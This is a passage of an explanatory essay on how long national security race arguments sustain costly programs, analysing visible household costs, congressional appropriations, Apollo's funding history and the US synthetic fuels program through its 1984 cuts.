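# How long national security arguments can sustain a technology program that is costly at home

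## What is a race argument, and how do we tell when it has failed?

Governments often defend expensive technology programs on national security grounds, particularly by saying that a rival country will otherwise get there first. American officials have made similar arguments for the Apollo moon landings, synthetic fuel, semiconductor factories and, with China as the rival, artificial intelligence. On September 18, 1963, President John F. Kennedy told James Webb, the head of NASA, that unless the Russians did something spectacular he could defend the moon program only under "a national security rather than a prestige label". He said this because the program had become expensive while public interest was fading. The conversation was private, and the JFK Library (2011) released a recording of it almost half a century later.

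Whether a label like that works, and for how long, depends partly on the threat, and also on what people are paying and whether they know it.

### The argument and its neighbors

A national security argument is the claim that the country needs a program for its protection, whatever the program's other merits. A race argument adds that the program must move fast because a rival state will otherwise get there first.

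The deadline makes a race argument hard to resist. Someone can accept that the country needs a technology and still want to build it slowly, cheaply, or after the next election, but that position is hard to defend when any delay helps the rival. But the argument also depends on a rival who is visibly competing. If the rival drops out, the reason for hurry goes too. If the rival achieves something sudden and impressive, as the Soviet Union did with the satellite Sputnik in 1957, support for the program can revive. Such an event is a rival shock, and Kennedy was admitting that he didn't have one when he said "unless the Russians".

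Officials rarely make a race argument by itself. They also offer prestige, jobs, economic growth and scientific discovery as reasons, often together. Webb, for example, answered Kennedy by citing national power, the economy and the origin of the universe. A rough way to separate these reasons is to ask which would remain if the rival vanished. A factory would still employ people in its district and a new industry would still add to growth, but the race argument would no longer apply.

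Countries also race for prestige. Strictly, an appeal to prestige is a race argument only when someone argues that losing would leave the country weaker or less safe. According to the JFK Library (2001), a tape from November 1962 shows Kennedy insisting that the United States land on the moon before the Soviet Union. So by the autumn of 1963 he had been pursuing a race for some time but still lacked a security reason for it. In practice, politicians move between the two kinds of argument, sometimes within a sentence, so the line can be blurry.

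If a program survives because it employs people in many congressional districts, we can infer little from its survival about how persuasive the race argument was.

### What households pay, and what they notice

Household cost means what a program costs ordinary people, and it takes three forms. People pay higher taxes, or the government spends less on something else they wanted. Prices rise, as when a tariff makes imports more expensive or a utility raises its regulated electricity rates to cover the cost of new plants. People also bear burdens where they live, such as noise, traffic, lost land or a strained water supply.

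None of this has to be noticeable. In 1990 the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold set out two conditions that a policy must meet before it moves votes, and Hamel (2024), in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, put the second of them to a test. People must be able to see the effect in daily life: they notice a new tax, but probably not a few cents on a loaf of bread. They must also be able to trace the effect to government, and to particular politicians. A visible cost is a household cost that meets both conditions, so that people notice it and can trace it to the program. (Arnold himself kept the word "visible" for the noticing.)

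Hamel's test used two job programs of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid workers directly. The Public Works Administration gave money to private contractors, who hired and paid the workers. Counties at the 90th percentile of Works Progress spending gave the Democrats, who had created both programs, about 1.46 percentage points more of the vote than counties at the 10th percentile would have. Spending through the contractors had no discernible effect on the vote.

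That is good evidence that traceability matters, with two reservations. It concerns benefits, and people may look harder for someone to blame than for someone to thank, so they might punish politicians even for costs that are harder to trace. Hamel also notes an earlier finding, by Rendleman and Yoder, that governors gained votes from a tax credit even though many recipients don't realize that government is behind it. Hamel adds that when leaders of both parties back a policy, voters can't use their ballots to reward one side for it. Presumably they can't punish one side either, so a national security program with support from both parties could become quite expensive, and visibly so, before any politician lost a seat over it.

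An invented example shows how much the way people pay for a program matters. Suppose a program costs $12 billion a year in a country of 100 million households, an average of $120 per household.

- The government raises the money through income tax. The $120 disappears into a tax payment of several thousand dollars, most of which employers withhold before the worker ever sees it.
- The government raises it through a levy on fuel. A household that buys 600 gallons a year pays 20 cents more per gallon. Drivers notice 20 cents, at least for a few weeks, but pump prices move by that much for all sorts of reasons, and hardly anyone could say which part of the price belongs to the program.
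- Utilities collect it through a separate line on the power bill: "Strategic Technology Charge, $10.00". Twelve times a year the household reads the name of the program next to its price.

The average household loses $120 in each case, but only the power bill makes the cost unmistakable. If the utility folded the $10 into its ordinary rate, the cost would be much like the fuel levy, which people may notice but can't easily trace.

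Real payment systems behave in roughly this way. In *E-ZTax*, Finkelstein found that after toll roads and bridges introduced electronic collection, drivers who paid electronically were much less aware of what they paid, and tolls ended up 20 to 40 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Officials also became less careful about the timing of elections when they set tolls. So a cost that people can't see may also grow faster. The property tax is at the other extreme. In *The Hated Property Tax*, Cabral and Hoxby (2012) call it almost certainly the most noticeable major tax in the United States. It is also the least popular, and the only major tax whose revenue has fallen as a share of income. They suspect that people dislike it, and that its revenue has fallen, because it is so noticeable. That seems plausible, though people may have other reasons to dislike it.

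A government can also borrow, so that today's households don't pay the bill. *Borrowing Support for War* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2017) used survey experiments in the United States and Britain to compare support for a war paid for by taxes with support for one paid for by debt. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Debt Finance Leads to War and Defense Spending* (2018), Kreps said that a war tax lowered support for the same war by about 16 percent. She gave the example of a fall from 50 percent support to 35, so she seems to have meant percentage points. The drop was similar across countries and parties. Consistent with these findings, the US government cut taxes and borrowed the whole cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *How Are America's Wars Financed*, a review of Kreps's book on war finance in the Texas National Security Review.

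This matters more for a national security argument than for most others, because security is the sort of purpose governments borrow for. In the same Niskanen interview, the political scientist Matt DiGiuseppe described a worldwide pattern in which states that can borrow easily spend more on their militaries, and still more under threat, while threatened states without credit don't make up the difference. A government with good credit can put off the choice between weapons and social programs. The cost to households falls on later taxpayers and is very hard to feel in the year the decision is made.

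Local burdens, by contrast, may be a tiny share of the national bill, but the people who live next to them can't miss them. *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2015) describes the general problem that airports, jails and waste sites serve a whole region, but one community has to host them. Stokes studied wind power in Ontario. *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished* (Stokes 2015) reports that in areas with turbines, the provincial party that had introduced the policy lost between 4 and 10 percent of its vote share, although most people typically support environmental policy.

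Local burdens do not always turn into votes against a program. In the United States, according to JOP Blog's *Not in My Backyard*, wind power helped the Democrats in Congress who favored renewable energy. The post's explanation is that such projects can bring a district economic gains. Whether a local burden leads people to vote against a program may therefore depend a good deal on what the host community gets in return.

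### How Congress gives money and takes it back

Discontent changes a federal program only when it leads to a decision, usually by Congress. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the two kinds of law Congress uses. An authorization permits a program to exist but provides no money, and Congress need not fund everything it has authorized. An appropriation, normally passed each year, provides the money. Congress can also provide money for several years or until the agency has spent it, and it can keep funding a program after the authorization has expired. When Congress has not passed its appropriations by the start of the fiscal year on October 1, as is nearly always the case, it typically passes a stopgap law that continues funding at last year's rate, which favors existing programs. Congress ordinarily defunds a program by appropriating less for it the next time.

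Cancelling money that Congress has already provided requires a law called a rescission. Under a 1974 act, the president can propose one and the Senate can pass it by simple majority. The Rescissions Act of 2025, which cancelled $9 billion, was the first success for this procedure since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). The president may also withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. If the proposal arrives late enough in the fiscal year, the money expires before the 45 days are up, without a vote. The Trump administration used this "pocket rescission" on foreign aid in 2025 and again in September 2026, on $810 million for health, education and other programs. Senior appropriators from both parties called the second one illegal, according to Roll Call's *White House cancels health,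 education funds approved by Congress* (2026). Money that Congress has made available until spent can't lapse this way, so a program's safety depends on the terms of its appropriation as well as the amount.

Some programs run mostly on private money, so Congress has little funding to withhold from them. These programs are hurt instead by decisions about permission, such as a county refusing a permit, a state regulator turning down a rate increase, or a legislature passing a moratorium (a temporary ban on new projects).

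### Four dates, and what counts as failure

Recording the same four dates for each program helps us compare programs as different as a moon landing and a subsidy for chip factories.

- Launch: the public decision that commits the government to the program.
- Peak funding: the year in which the program received the most money. Appropriations and actual payments can peak in different years, because agencies pay out an appropriation over time.
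- First binding cut: the first decision that takes money, permission or scope away from the program against its backers' wishes. A hostile speech doesn't count, and neither does a decline that the backers planned, such as the fall in spending after construction ends.
- End: the point at which the program stops, with its goal reached or not.

The time from launch to the first binding cut is the best available proxy for how long the argument held. If a program lasts for decades after that cut, something other than the original argument is probably sustaining it.

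"How long did it last?" can still have three different answers for one program, depending on whether one looks at opinion polls, budgets or the program's survival. People answer polls without having to pay for the program, and the war finance experiments suggest many would answer differently if the question mentioned a tax. Polls can also shift long before policy does. Kennedy thought the public was losing interest in 1963, six years before the landing.

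Budgets are better evidence because they show what officials did, but they show it late. This year's money often pays for contracts from earlier years, and a budget that stays level in dollars loses value to inflation even though nobody has voted to cut it. A program's survival is the weakest evidence of whether the argument for it has failed. DiGiuseppe points out that military contractors deliberately spread their work over many districts, which makes a program hard to cancel whatever people think of its purpose. A program can also end because it succeeded.

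Using the first binding cut as the sign of failure avoids some of these problems, but we still need to know why officials made the cut. Congress may trim a program because the rival has fallen behind or because the machine doesn't work, and a cut made for either reason isn't much evidence about household cost. The race argument fails most clearly when its backers are still making it, the rival is still in the race, and officials cut the program anyway because of what it costs people at home. Few real cuts meet all these conditions, and for most of them we have to work out the reasons from hearings, votes and the officials' own accounts.

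The record has other weaknesses that no choice of dates will fix. Only a handful of large programs can be compared, and most are American, so they share a system of yearly appropriations that other countries may not have. In each program several things changed at once, such as a president leaving office, a war diverting the money, a price collapsing or the rival stumbling. With so few cases, nobody can isolate the effect of cost. The sample is also skewed toward success, because race arguments that failed to get a program started left no launch date to record. The more careful studies, which use comparison groups and experiments, deal with tolls, wars, wind turbines and New Deal jobs, so they apply to technology programs only by analogy.

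## Did the race with the Soviet Union keep Apollo funded?

The race with the Soviet Union seems to have protected funding for the Moon landing and very little else. Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost*. It met its deadline, but NASA's budget began to fall four years before the landing, and most Americans were never keen on the expense.

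### A goal picked to be winnable

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first human into orbit. Kennedy asked whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" in space, perhaps by sending a man to the moon and back. Vice President Lyndon Johnson replied in an April 28 memo, reprinted in the document collection *Exploring the Unknown*, that a moon landing by 1966 or 1967 was the first dramatic project the United States could win. The Soviet Union was ahead in manned flight, so a nearer goal would have favored the Soviets.

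The deadline also came out of the rivalry. American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* mentions some evidence that planners first chose 1967 because it was the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, which they expected the Soviets to mark with something spectacular in space. NASA wanted two more years in case of trouble, and the White House agreed to promise a landing by the end of the decade. The program needed the extra time, since the landing came only five months before the decade ended.

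Kennedy announced the goal to Congress on May 25, 1961, and NASA's appropriation almost quadrupled over the next two years. By November 1962 the cost was bothering him. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) quotes a tape on which he told Webb, "I am not that interested in space." Kennedy complained that they had wrecked the budget and said that only the schedule could justify spending so much. At about the same time, his advisers asked him in a *Memorandum for the President* whether space programs should be exempt from the tight limits on the rest of the fiscal 1964 budget.

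### Kennedy looks for a way out

When Kennedy met Webb again on September 18, 1963, he expected no spectacular American spaceflight for more than a year, and he faced an election at the end of that time. If the Russians didn't produce one either, he said, it would be "open season next year". The JFK Library transcript shows that he had few ways to defend the program. He asked Webb whether instruments could do the same job much more cheaply. He wanted to find a military use for the program, because without one a moon landing "does look like a stunt", but the military was apparently resisting. Webb wondered whether putting a military man in charge would help, but Kennedy didn't think they should do that yet.

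Webb told Kennedy that with enough money in 1964 and 1965 NASA would "get over the hump", after which spending would drop. He thought NASA still had a fighting chance of landing within the decade with a few hundred million dollars less in each year. Kennedy worried that a cut to $5.15 billion would delay them by a year.

Two days later, on September 20, Kennedy proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the moon together. Within one week he had looked for a way to present the program as national security and offered to call off the race. Both could have eased the problem of cost, since a military purpose would have made the spending easier to defend and a partner might have shared it. The Soviet government did not take up the offer. Congress wrote into NASA's appropriation a ban on spending the money on a joint landing without its consent.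 It also gave NASA $5.1 billion, slightly less than the figure Kennedy had been worrying about.

### The money, year by year

Fiscal years then began on July 1, so fiscal 1964 started on July 1, 1963. The requests and appropriations up to fiscal 1968 come from NASA (2023), the later amounts from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, and the shares of federal spending from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*.

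| Fiscal year | President's request ($ million) | Provided by Congress ($ million) | Cut by Congress | NASA's share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1,940 | 1,825 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 3,787 | 3,674 | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 5,712 | 5,100 | 10.7% | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5,445 | 5,250 | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5,260 | 5,175 | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 5,012 | 4,968 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 5,100 | 4,589 | 10.0% | 2.7% |
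| 1969 | – | 3,991 | – | 2.3% |
| 1970 | – | 3,746 | – | 1.9% |
| 1971 | – | 3,311 | – | 1.6% |
| 1972 | – | 3,307 | – | 1.5% |
| 1973 | – | 3,406 | – | 1.3% |

Even after the large cut in 1963, NASA received 39 percent more than the year before. The White House later asked for another $141 million for that year's research and development, and Congress approved about half. Appropriations peaked in fiscal 1965, and spending peaked a year later at $5.9 billion.

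Some of the decline after that was inevitable, because a program like Apollo costs most while engineers are designing and building the machines and less once crews are flying them. This was the hump that Webb had described. Construction money fell first, from $680 million in fiscal 1964 to $60 million two years later. The money for developing and flying Apollo then fell from $2.9 billion in fiscal 1967 to $2 billion in fiscal 1969, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site. Congress cut the Apollo request by only about $50 million for fiscal 1968 and $14 million for fiscal 1969, so nearly all of the $900 million drop was already in the president's requests. NASA's whole budget fell by just under $1 billion over the same period.

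The political cuts fell on the projects meant to follow Apollo. NASA wanted these to grow as Apollo shrank, and for fiscal 1967 it asked for $5.58 billion, more than it had ever received. President Johnson cut that to $5.01 billion before it reached Congress, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, so a president's request doesn't reliably show what the engineers had planned. The Planetary Society concludes, however, that Apollo had the money it needed for the landing itself when it needed it.

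### What the public thought

Public opinion can't explain either the rise or the fall of Apollo's funding very well. Pollsters repeatedly asked, "Would you favor or oppose US government spending to send astronauts to the Moon?" Launius finds only one poll on that question in the 1960s, in October 1965, in which a majority was in favor. There was no majority even in June 1961, just after Kennedy's speech.

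Polls found a majority who thought Apollo was worth the cost only once, in July 1969, when 53 percent said so at the time of the first landing. In April 1970, the pollster Harris asked whether the landing had been worth $4 billion a year for nine years, and 39 percent said yes and 56 percent no, according to an essay on space polling in the journal The New Atlantis. The Harris question stated the price, which probably explains some of the difference, but enthusiasm for the landing must have been fading as well.

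In the summer of 1965, polls found that a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and 16 percent wanted to increase it. About six months before the 1969 landing, 40 percent wanted cuts and 14 percent wanted an increase. Opinion had shifted only a little, while NASA's appropriation had fallen by roughly a quarter. Launius warns that answers to questions about funding depend heavily on the wording. When pollsters asked the looser question of whether the government was spending too much on space, between 45 and 60 percent agreed throughout the decade.

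Most people cared little about the race itself. In 1964, 26 percent wanted to "go all out to beat the Russians in a manned-flight to the moon", and 66 percent thought this was not too important. In 1965, 4 percent ranked "reaching the moon before Russia does" among their top three priorities for the government. By 1967, a third thought it was important to get there first.

Harris also asked whether people would want to continue the space program at its current rate if the Russians were not in space. The New Atlantis compared the answers with those to the $4 billion question and found that the rivalry raised support slightly. The comparison is rough, because only one of the questions mentioned the cost. Still, the essay suggests that lawmakers and presidents felt the urgency more than the public did, which fits the other poll results.

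Politicians could presumably ignore lukewarm opinion because hardly anyone felt the cost. NASA spent roughly $100 per American household in fiscal 1966, but tax returns didn't list it separately. Many people may have learned the price from pollsters. A Gallup poll in May 1961 found about twice as much support when the question left out the cost. Apollo's cost to households was therefore substantial but not very visible until the Vietnam War forced Johnson to ask for a tax.

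### How a war tax turned NASA into a source of savings

Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director from June 1965 to January 1968, left two accounts of the Vietnam budget, one recorded soon afterwards and one thirty years later. The earlier account, an oral history titled *Interview II* (Schultze, 1969), describes how the administration budgeted about $10 billion for the war in fiscal 1967. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had drawn up that budget as if the war would end that year, because he didn't want to write the generals a blank check. The war went on and grew, and it cost $10 billion to $12 billion more than budgeted.

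Schultze urged Johnson to raise taxes in May 1966, but nobody in the administration would say publicly how much more the war would cost. That made a tax increase almost impossible to ask for, since Republicans would want to know what it was for. Johnson also feared for his Great Society programs, the new spending on poverty, health and education, because he expected Congress to make him choose between them and the war. He therefore waited until 1967 to propose a surcharge, an extra tax set as a percentage of the income tax people already owed. Congress took about a year and a half to pass it.

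A surcharge is among the easiest taxes to notice and trace. Congress demanded spending cuts in exchange, and NASA was an obvious place to find them. According to The Space Review's *Astronauts, guns, and butter*, which prints Schultze's 1999 interview for a radio program, the administration agreed to cut about $2.5 billion, and Schultze proposed taking roughly $350 million of it from space. NASA would have provided 14 percent of the savings, though it received little more than 3 percent of federal spending. Schultze thought this was only slightly more than NASA's fair share of the spending that could actually be cut, which presumably excluded things like the war, Social Security and interest on the debt. When more of the budget is off limits, cuts fall harder on programs like Apollo.

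In early 1966 Schultze had already recommended delaying the landing itself into the 1970s and cancelling the projects that were to follow it, which together would have saved the second-largest amount on his list of cuts. Johnson refused. Schultze tried again in August 1967, seven months after a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts, arguing that NASA would probably miss the deadline anyway. He wrote that NASA should "abandon this goal now" because the country had other priorities, and not wait for technical trouble to force the decision a year later. Johnson kept the goal but reluctantly accepted some cuts to Apollo's budget.

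In 1999 Schultze couldn't remember why he had made that argument, and insisted that he had only wanted to slow the program down. The memo is better evidence than his later recollection, and its phrase "abandon this goal" is fairly plain. But even abandoning the goal would have meant missing the end-of-decade deadline, and he never seems to have believed that he could stop the landing itself. He said in the interview that going to the moon was set in concrete, and that doing it by the end of the decade was in soft concrete that was hardening fast.

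Johnson defended the rest of NASA less energetically. When he signed its authorization in August 1967, he said he would not oppose the reductions Congress wanted. He said the federal deficit might reach $29 billion instead of the forecast $8.1 billion, and the country would have "to distinguish between the necessary and the desirable". Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* treats that year as the start of a long period of austerity in space. The 10 percent surcharge on income tax finally became law in June 1968, together with a requirement to cut spending by $6 billion. NASA's appropriation for the fiscal year that began a few days later was 13 percent lower than the previous year's.

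### Necessary and desirable

The way Congress divided the 1967 cut suggests that the race argument protected the moon landing much more than NASA's other programs. Apollo lost 2 percent of its request, while Apollo Applications, a plan to reuse the moon hardware that later became the Skylab space station, lost 31 percent. Space science lost 22 percent, and Congress eliminated one of its programs, Voyager, a plan to send unmanned spacecraft to Mars (the famous probes of that name came later). Congress also made a heavy cut to NERVA, a nuclear rocket engine that might have carried people further than the moon. The gap widened the following year, when Johnson asked for about $440 million for Apollo Applications and it ended up with $150 million, while Apollo got more than 99 percent of its request.

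Unlike the programs whose budgets were cut, Apollo had a rival, a deadline and a public promise. Nobody was telling voters that the country would be less safe if the Soviet Union got to a space station first. Apollo was also much further along. NASA had already bought most of the equipment, so stopping it would have saved less and wasted more than stopping the others. Johnson also had personal reasons to protect Apollo, since he had recommended the goal in 1961 and much of the work was in Texas. Because all these reasons favored Apollo, it is hard to say how much of its protection came from the race.

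It is also unclear how much of a race remained. By 1966, after a run of successful Gemini flights, many Americans believed the United States had won. American Spacecraft's *Objectives, Plans, and Budgets* describes how the original motivation dwindled once the country was clearly level with the Soviet Union and probably well ahead. The Soviets were still building a moon rocket, but they were doing so in secret, so it could do little to alarm American taxpayers.

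The first binding cut is best dated to 1967, six years after Kennedy's speech. The 1963 trim still left NASA with far more money than the year before. Johnson was mostly responsible for the squeeze on the fiscal 1967 budget, and spending on Apollo's facilities was due to fall then anyway. In 1967, by contrast, Johnson asked for an increase, but Congress imposed a 10 percent cut and killed a major project. The landing program suffered no cut of any size until after it had succeeded.

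### After the landing

In July 1969, just before the first landing, NASA planned nine more flights to the moon. Two months later, a panel that included Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed several plans for what might follow. The most ambitious called for a base on the moon in 1980 and a flight to Mars in 1983, and would cost $8 billion a year by 1976. Even the cheapest needed more than $4 billion a year. Neither got much support. President Richard Nixon's budget office had meanwhile given NASA a target of $3.5 billion for fiscal 1971, assuming that after the landing some of NASA's money could be used to relieve pressure on the rest of the budget.

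From then on, Apollo "lost its immunity to cutbacks", according to the launch-site history on Apollo Explorer. By March 1970 NASA had dropped Apollo 20, and in September it cancelled Apollo 18 and 19. Few people fought for the lost missions. The *New York Times* had already reported a sense of anticlimax about the second landing. Lunar scientists, who might have been expected to defend the missions, had been complaining that flights came too quickly for them to study the rocks from one before planning the next. The last crew left the moon in December 1972.

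In July 1975 the last Apollo spacecraft docked in orbit with a Soviet Soyuz, twelve years after Kennedy had offered the Soviets a joint trip to the Moon. According to the launch-site history, better relations with the Soviet Union were probably the biggest reason for Apollo's decline. That may be too strong. Relations had been improving for some time, but NASA cancelled the last three landings before the two governments agreed to the joint flight in 1972, so the flight marks the end of the race better than it explains the cuts.

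### Was it the race, the deadline or the contracts?

Polls show that most of the public never accepted the race argument, and Congress cut NASA's budget by a tenth in 1967, as soon as the Vietnam War made money tight. Both facts are evidence that the argument failed. But Congress cut the parts of NASA that the argument didn't cover, and Johnson twice rejected Schultze's advice to give up the landing date. The case for failure would be much stronger if he had accepted it.

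The dates best fit the view that the race argument held until the deadline and no longer. Apollo kept nearly everything it asked for up to July 1969 and lost three missions in the fourteen months after. But by 1967 politicians may have supported the program because they didn't want to be seen breaking a dead president's promise, rather than because they still feared losing. In that case, the race argument mattered mainly because it led the government to make a specific, dated and very public commitment in 1961, before anyone had felt the cost, and that commitment then kept Apollo funded.

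Success also ended the program, probably in two stages. Success in orbit in 1965 and 1966 made the race look won, which weakened the case for anything beyond the landing. Success on the moon then removed the case for more landings, because the race had a fixed goal. In its budget request for fiscal 1974, NASA said that Apollo had accomplished its planned objectives and needed no more money.

A different explanation is that contracts kept Apollo funded. The program's contractor workforce rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, and Webb managed his political alliances carefully. Schultze said liberals in Congress had not pressed much for cuts to space, because many of them came from states that received space money.

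Apollo's jobs in congressional districts explain the weak opposition, but they explain the cuts poorly. If Congress had been protecting jobs, it would have acted in 1967, when the moon work was running down and Apollo Applications could have kept people employed. Instead, Congress cut Apollo Applications by almost a third. The number of contractors' scientists and engineers on NASA work fell from 77,400 in the middle of 1966 to 51,350 two years later. According to NASA's figures, about two-thirds of all the scientists and engineers were in manned flight, so the losses must have reached many of the same districts. Jobs also don't easily explain why Apollo was safe in 1968 and exposed in 1970. There was less work left to protect by 1970, but the main change was that Americans had landed on the moon.

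Contracts alone don't produce budgets on Apollo's scale. Artemis, NASA's current effort to return to the moon, offers a rough comparison. Like Apollo, it had contractors in many states from the start. But Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, and Artemis will have spent about $105 billion by its own, according to Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. The race can't account for the whole difference, because Artemis also had half a century of earlier work to build on.

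National security arguments may have helped set a minimum for NASA's budget. In 1971 Nixon agreed to hold the budget at $3.3 billion to $3.4 billion a year, $400 million to $500 million above the planned level, and to find the money by cutting other programs, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Future of NASA* (1971). NASA's share of federal spending then settled at about 1 percent in the second half of the 1970s. By then the United States was cooperating with the Soviet Union in orbit, so the race can't have been what kept NASA funded.

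## Why did the synthetic fuels program lose its support within six years?

The synthetic fuels program lost its support mainly because oil got cheaper. Congress created it in June 1980, a year after long lines at gas stations, and President Ronald Reagan signed the law abolishing it in December 1985. Scandals and impossible targets made the program easier to end, but the biggest plant it helped to build ran well and still failed because market prices would not cover its costs. Drivers could judge the threat behind synthetic fuels from gas prices and noticed when it shrank, whereas most people had no way to measure the Soviet threat that Apollo's backers had cited.

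### Fuel from coal and rock

Synthetic fuels are oil and gas made from other materials, usually coal, oil shale (a rock that gives off oil when heated), tar sands or peat. Engineers can make liquid fuel from coal in two main ways. They can force hydrogen into the coal under high pressure at 400 to 600 degrees Celsius, or they can turn the coal into a gas with steam and pass the gas over a metal catalyst to form a liquid. According to *Synthetic Fuels* (Gerali, 2019), German chemists developed both methods between 1913 and 1925. By the end of the Second World War, twelve plants were supplying the German military, which had very little petroleum. The plants used large amounts of coal and energy, and Germany accepted the expense because of the war.

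The United States had plenty of coal but depended on other countries for much of its oil. In 1973 Arab producers stopped selling to it, and in 1979 the revolution in Iran disrupted supplies again. The price of oil rose about tenfold between 1973 and 1980. President Gerald Ford had already set a goal in January 1975 of a million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1985. His budget director recalled that goal in a memo asking him to decide how to pursue it (Lynn, in *Synthetic Fuels Commercialization Program*).

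Politicians treated dependence on imported oil as a matter of national security as well as economics. President Jimmy Carter said that overdependence on it threatened "our economic vitality and also our national security" (Carter, 1980, *Remarks Announcing the Nomination of John C. Sawhill*). Congress had taken a similar view the year before, when it debated a bill to promote synthetic fuels under a defense production law. Representative John Dingell of Michigan tried to limit the bill to fuel that the military needed, but the House rejected his amendment by 351 votes to 69, according to *Synthetic Fuels from Coal* (1979), a vote record by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. The bill's supporters argued that a severe fuel shortage was itself a military threat, even though the armed forces had their own reserves.

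The national security argument for synthetic fuels was about OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, which could hurt the United States by selling less oil. No rival was trying to make synthetic fuel first, but there was still a strong sense of urgency because many people thought the world's oil was running out. Some experts wanted a slower program of test plants, spread over many technologies, to find out what worked. Hans Landsberg and Michael Coda recalled in early 1983 in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, that the main objection to this plan was that it would "fail to send the proper signal to OPEC".

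### What Congress created in 1980

The House first approved a $3 billion program of purchase commitments and price guarantees. The Senate expanded it to $88 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1985), which attributes the final result partly to the coming election. The House passed the Energy Security Act by 317 to 93 on June 26, 1980, and Carter signed it four days later.

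The act created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, an independent federal body that worked mainly as an investment bank for private companies wanting to build plants. It also set national targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. To reach the first target, the country would have needed ten plants, each producing 50,000 barrels a day, and no one had built even one.

The $88 billion was a ceiling. *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy* (Rothberg, 1981, updated 1983), a Congressional Research Service brief, reports that the law authorized $20 billion at first and that the other $68 billion depended on Congress approving a long-term strategy from the corporation. Congress made up to about $17.5 billion available, and by the middle of 1982 the corporation had $14.9 billion, about a sixth of the $88 billion. The $88 billion itself came from a rough guess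 at the revenue from a new tax on oil companies' windfall profits and had little to do with what plants cost.

### How a price guarantee pays out

The law told the corporation to try guarantees and purchase agreements before it lent money itself. A price guarantee is a promise to make up the difference whenever the market price falls below an agreed level. Union Oil, later called Unocal, had one from the Energy Department for its shale plant in Colorado. The guarantee was worth $42.50 a barrel, up to a total of $400 million, and the company designed the plant to produce 10,000 barrels a day. If the plant had run at full capacity all year, and leaving inflation aside, the government would have paid roughly this:

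| Market price of oil | Payment per barrel | Payment per year | Time until the $400 million runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | nothing | nothing | never |
| $30 | $12.50 | $46 million | about 9 years |
| $15 | $27.50 | $100 million | about 4 years |

By 1983 the corporation was offering guarantees of around $60 a barrel, according to the Energy Bar Association's *Report of The Committee On Synthetic Fuels*. With oil at $30, that guarantee on 500,000 barrels a day would have cost about $5.5 billion a year and used up the corporation's $14.9 billion in less than three years.

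Payments under the guarantees are largest when oil is cheapest, which is also when people see the least need for an alternative. This is reasonable as insurance, because Americans were burning about 15 million barrels of oil a day, 30 times the 1987 target, so cheaper oil would have saved them far more than the guarantees cost. But it is hard to defend in a budget debate, because the subsidy is listed in the budget under the program's name, while the savings appear only as lower prices at the pump.

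A price guarantee costs the government nothing if the plant produces nothing, but under a loan guarantee the government has to repay the lenders if the project fails. The Energy Department had guaranteed up to $2.02 billion in loans to Great Plains, a plant in North Dakota that made gas from coal.

### The companies leave first

Oil prices began to slip in the spring of 1981 and slipped further from the middle of 1982. Companies reacted well before Congress did. In the spring of 1982 Exxon pulled out of Colony, the largest shale project, where it held a 60 percent share. Exxon's estimate of the project's cost had more than doubled from $3.5 billion, which would have brought the cost of the oil to around $100 a barrel. Ashland dropped a coal project in Kentucky, and SOHIO's departure stalled another in Wyoming.

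The corporation had been slow to start. Its board had no quorum under Reagan until October 1981, and its first call for proposals drew 68 but led to no awards. By the end of 1983 it had made one binding commitment, of up to $120 million in price guarantees for Cool Water, a plant in the California desert that turned coal into gas to generate electricity. Rothberg thought that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987, at most an eighth of the target, would be a major achievement.

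Landsberg and Coda thought the delay may have been lucky. If the corporation had quickly started several large plants, the government might by then have had to choose between paying out on its guarantees and adding more subsidies to finish the plants. But the delay also meant very few people had a job or a contract to lose when Congress turned against the program.

### Eighteen months of votes

Reagan's administration at first left the corporation's funding alone, but on May 25, 1984 he asked Congress to take back $9 billion of the $19 billion it had originally provided. His reasons were mostly about oil (Reagan 1984, *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Legislation*). When Congress created the corporation, he wrote, forecasters expected oil to cost $75 to $125 a barrel by 1990 and "the memories of gas lines lingered". The price of imported crude had since fallen by more than 25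 percent, and imports were a third lower than in 1980.

The House then rejected a procedural rule that would have protected the corporation from cuts, according to LCV's *Cutting Synthetic Fossil Fuel Subsidies I*. It chose to cut $5 billion rather than $10 billion, according to LCV's *Cutting Synthetic Fossil Fuel Subsidies II*. In the Senate, the synthetic fuels industry accepted a cut of about $5 billion, presumably to prevent a bigger one. Senators Bill Bradley, a Democrat, and Don Nickles, a Republican, tried to cut $9 billion but lost the vote, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 650* (1984).

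Congress made its first binding cuts to the corporation's funding four years after the program's launch. It had taken back $300 million in 1981, but that money was for the Energy Department's preliminary studies, not for the corporation. Accounts of the total cut in the fourth year range from $5.5 billion to the $7.2 billion in EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, perhaps because some leave out a smaller cut. Late that year Congress also dropped the production targets.

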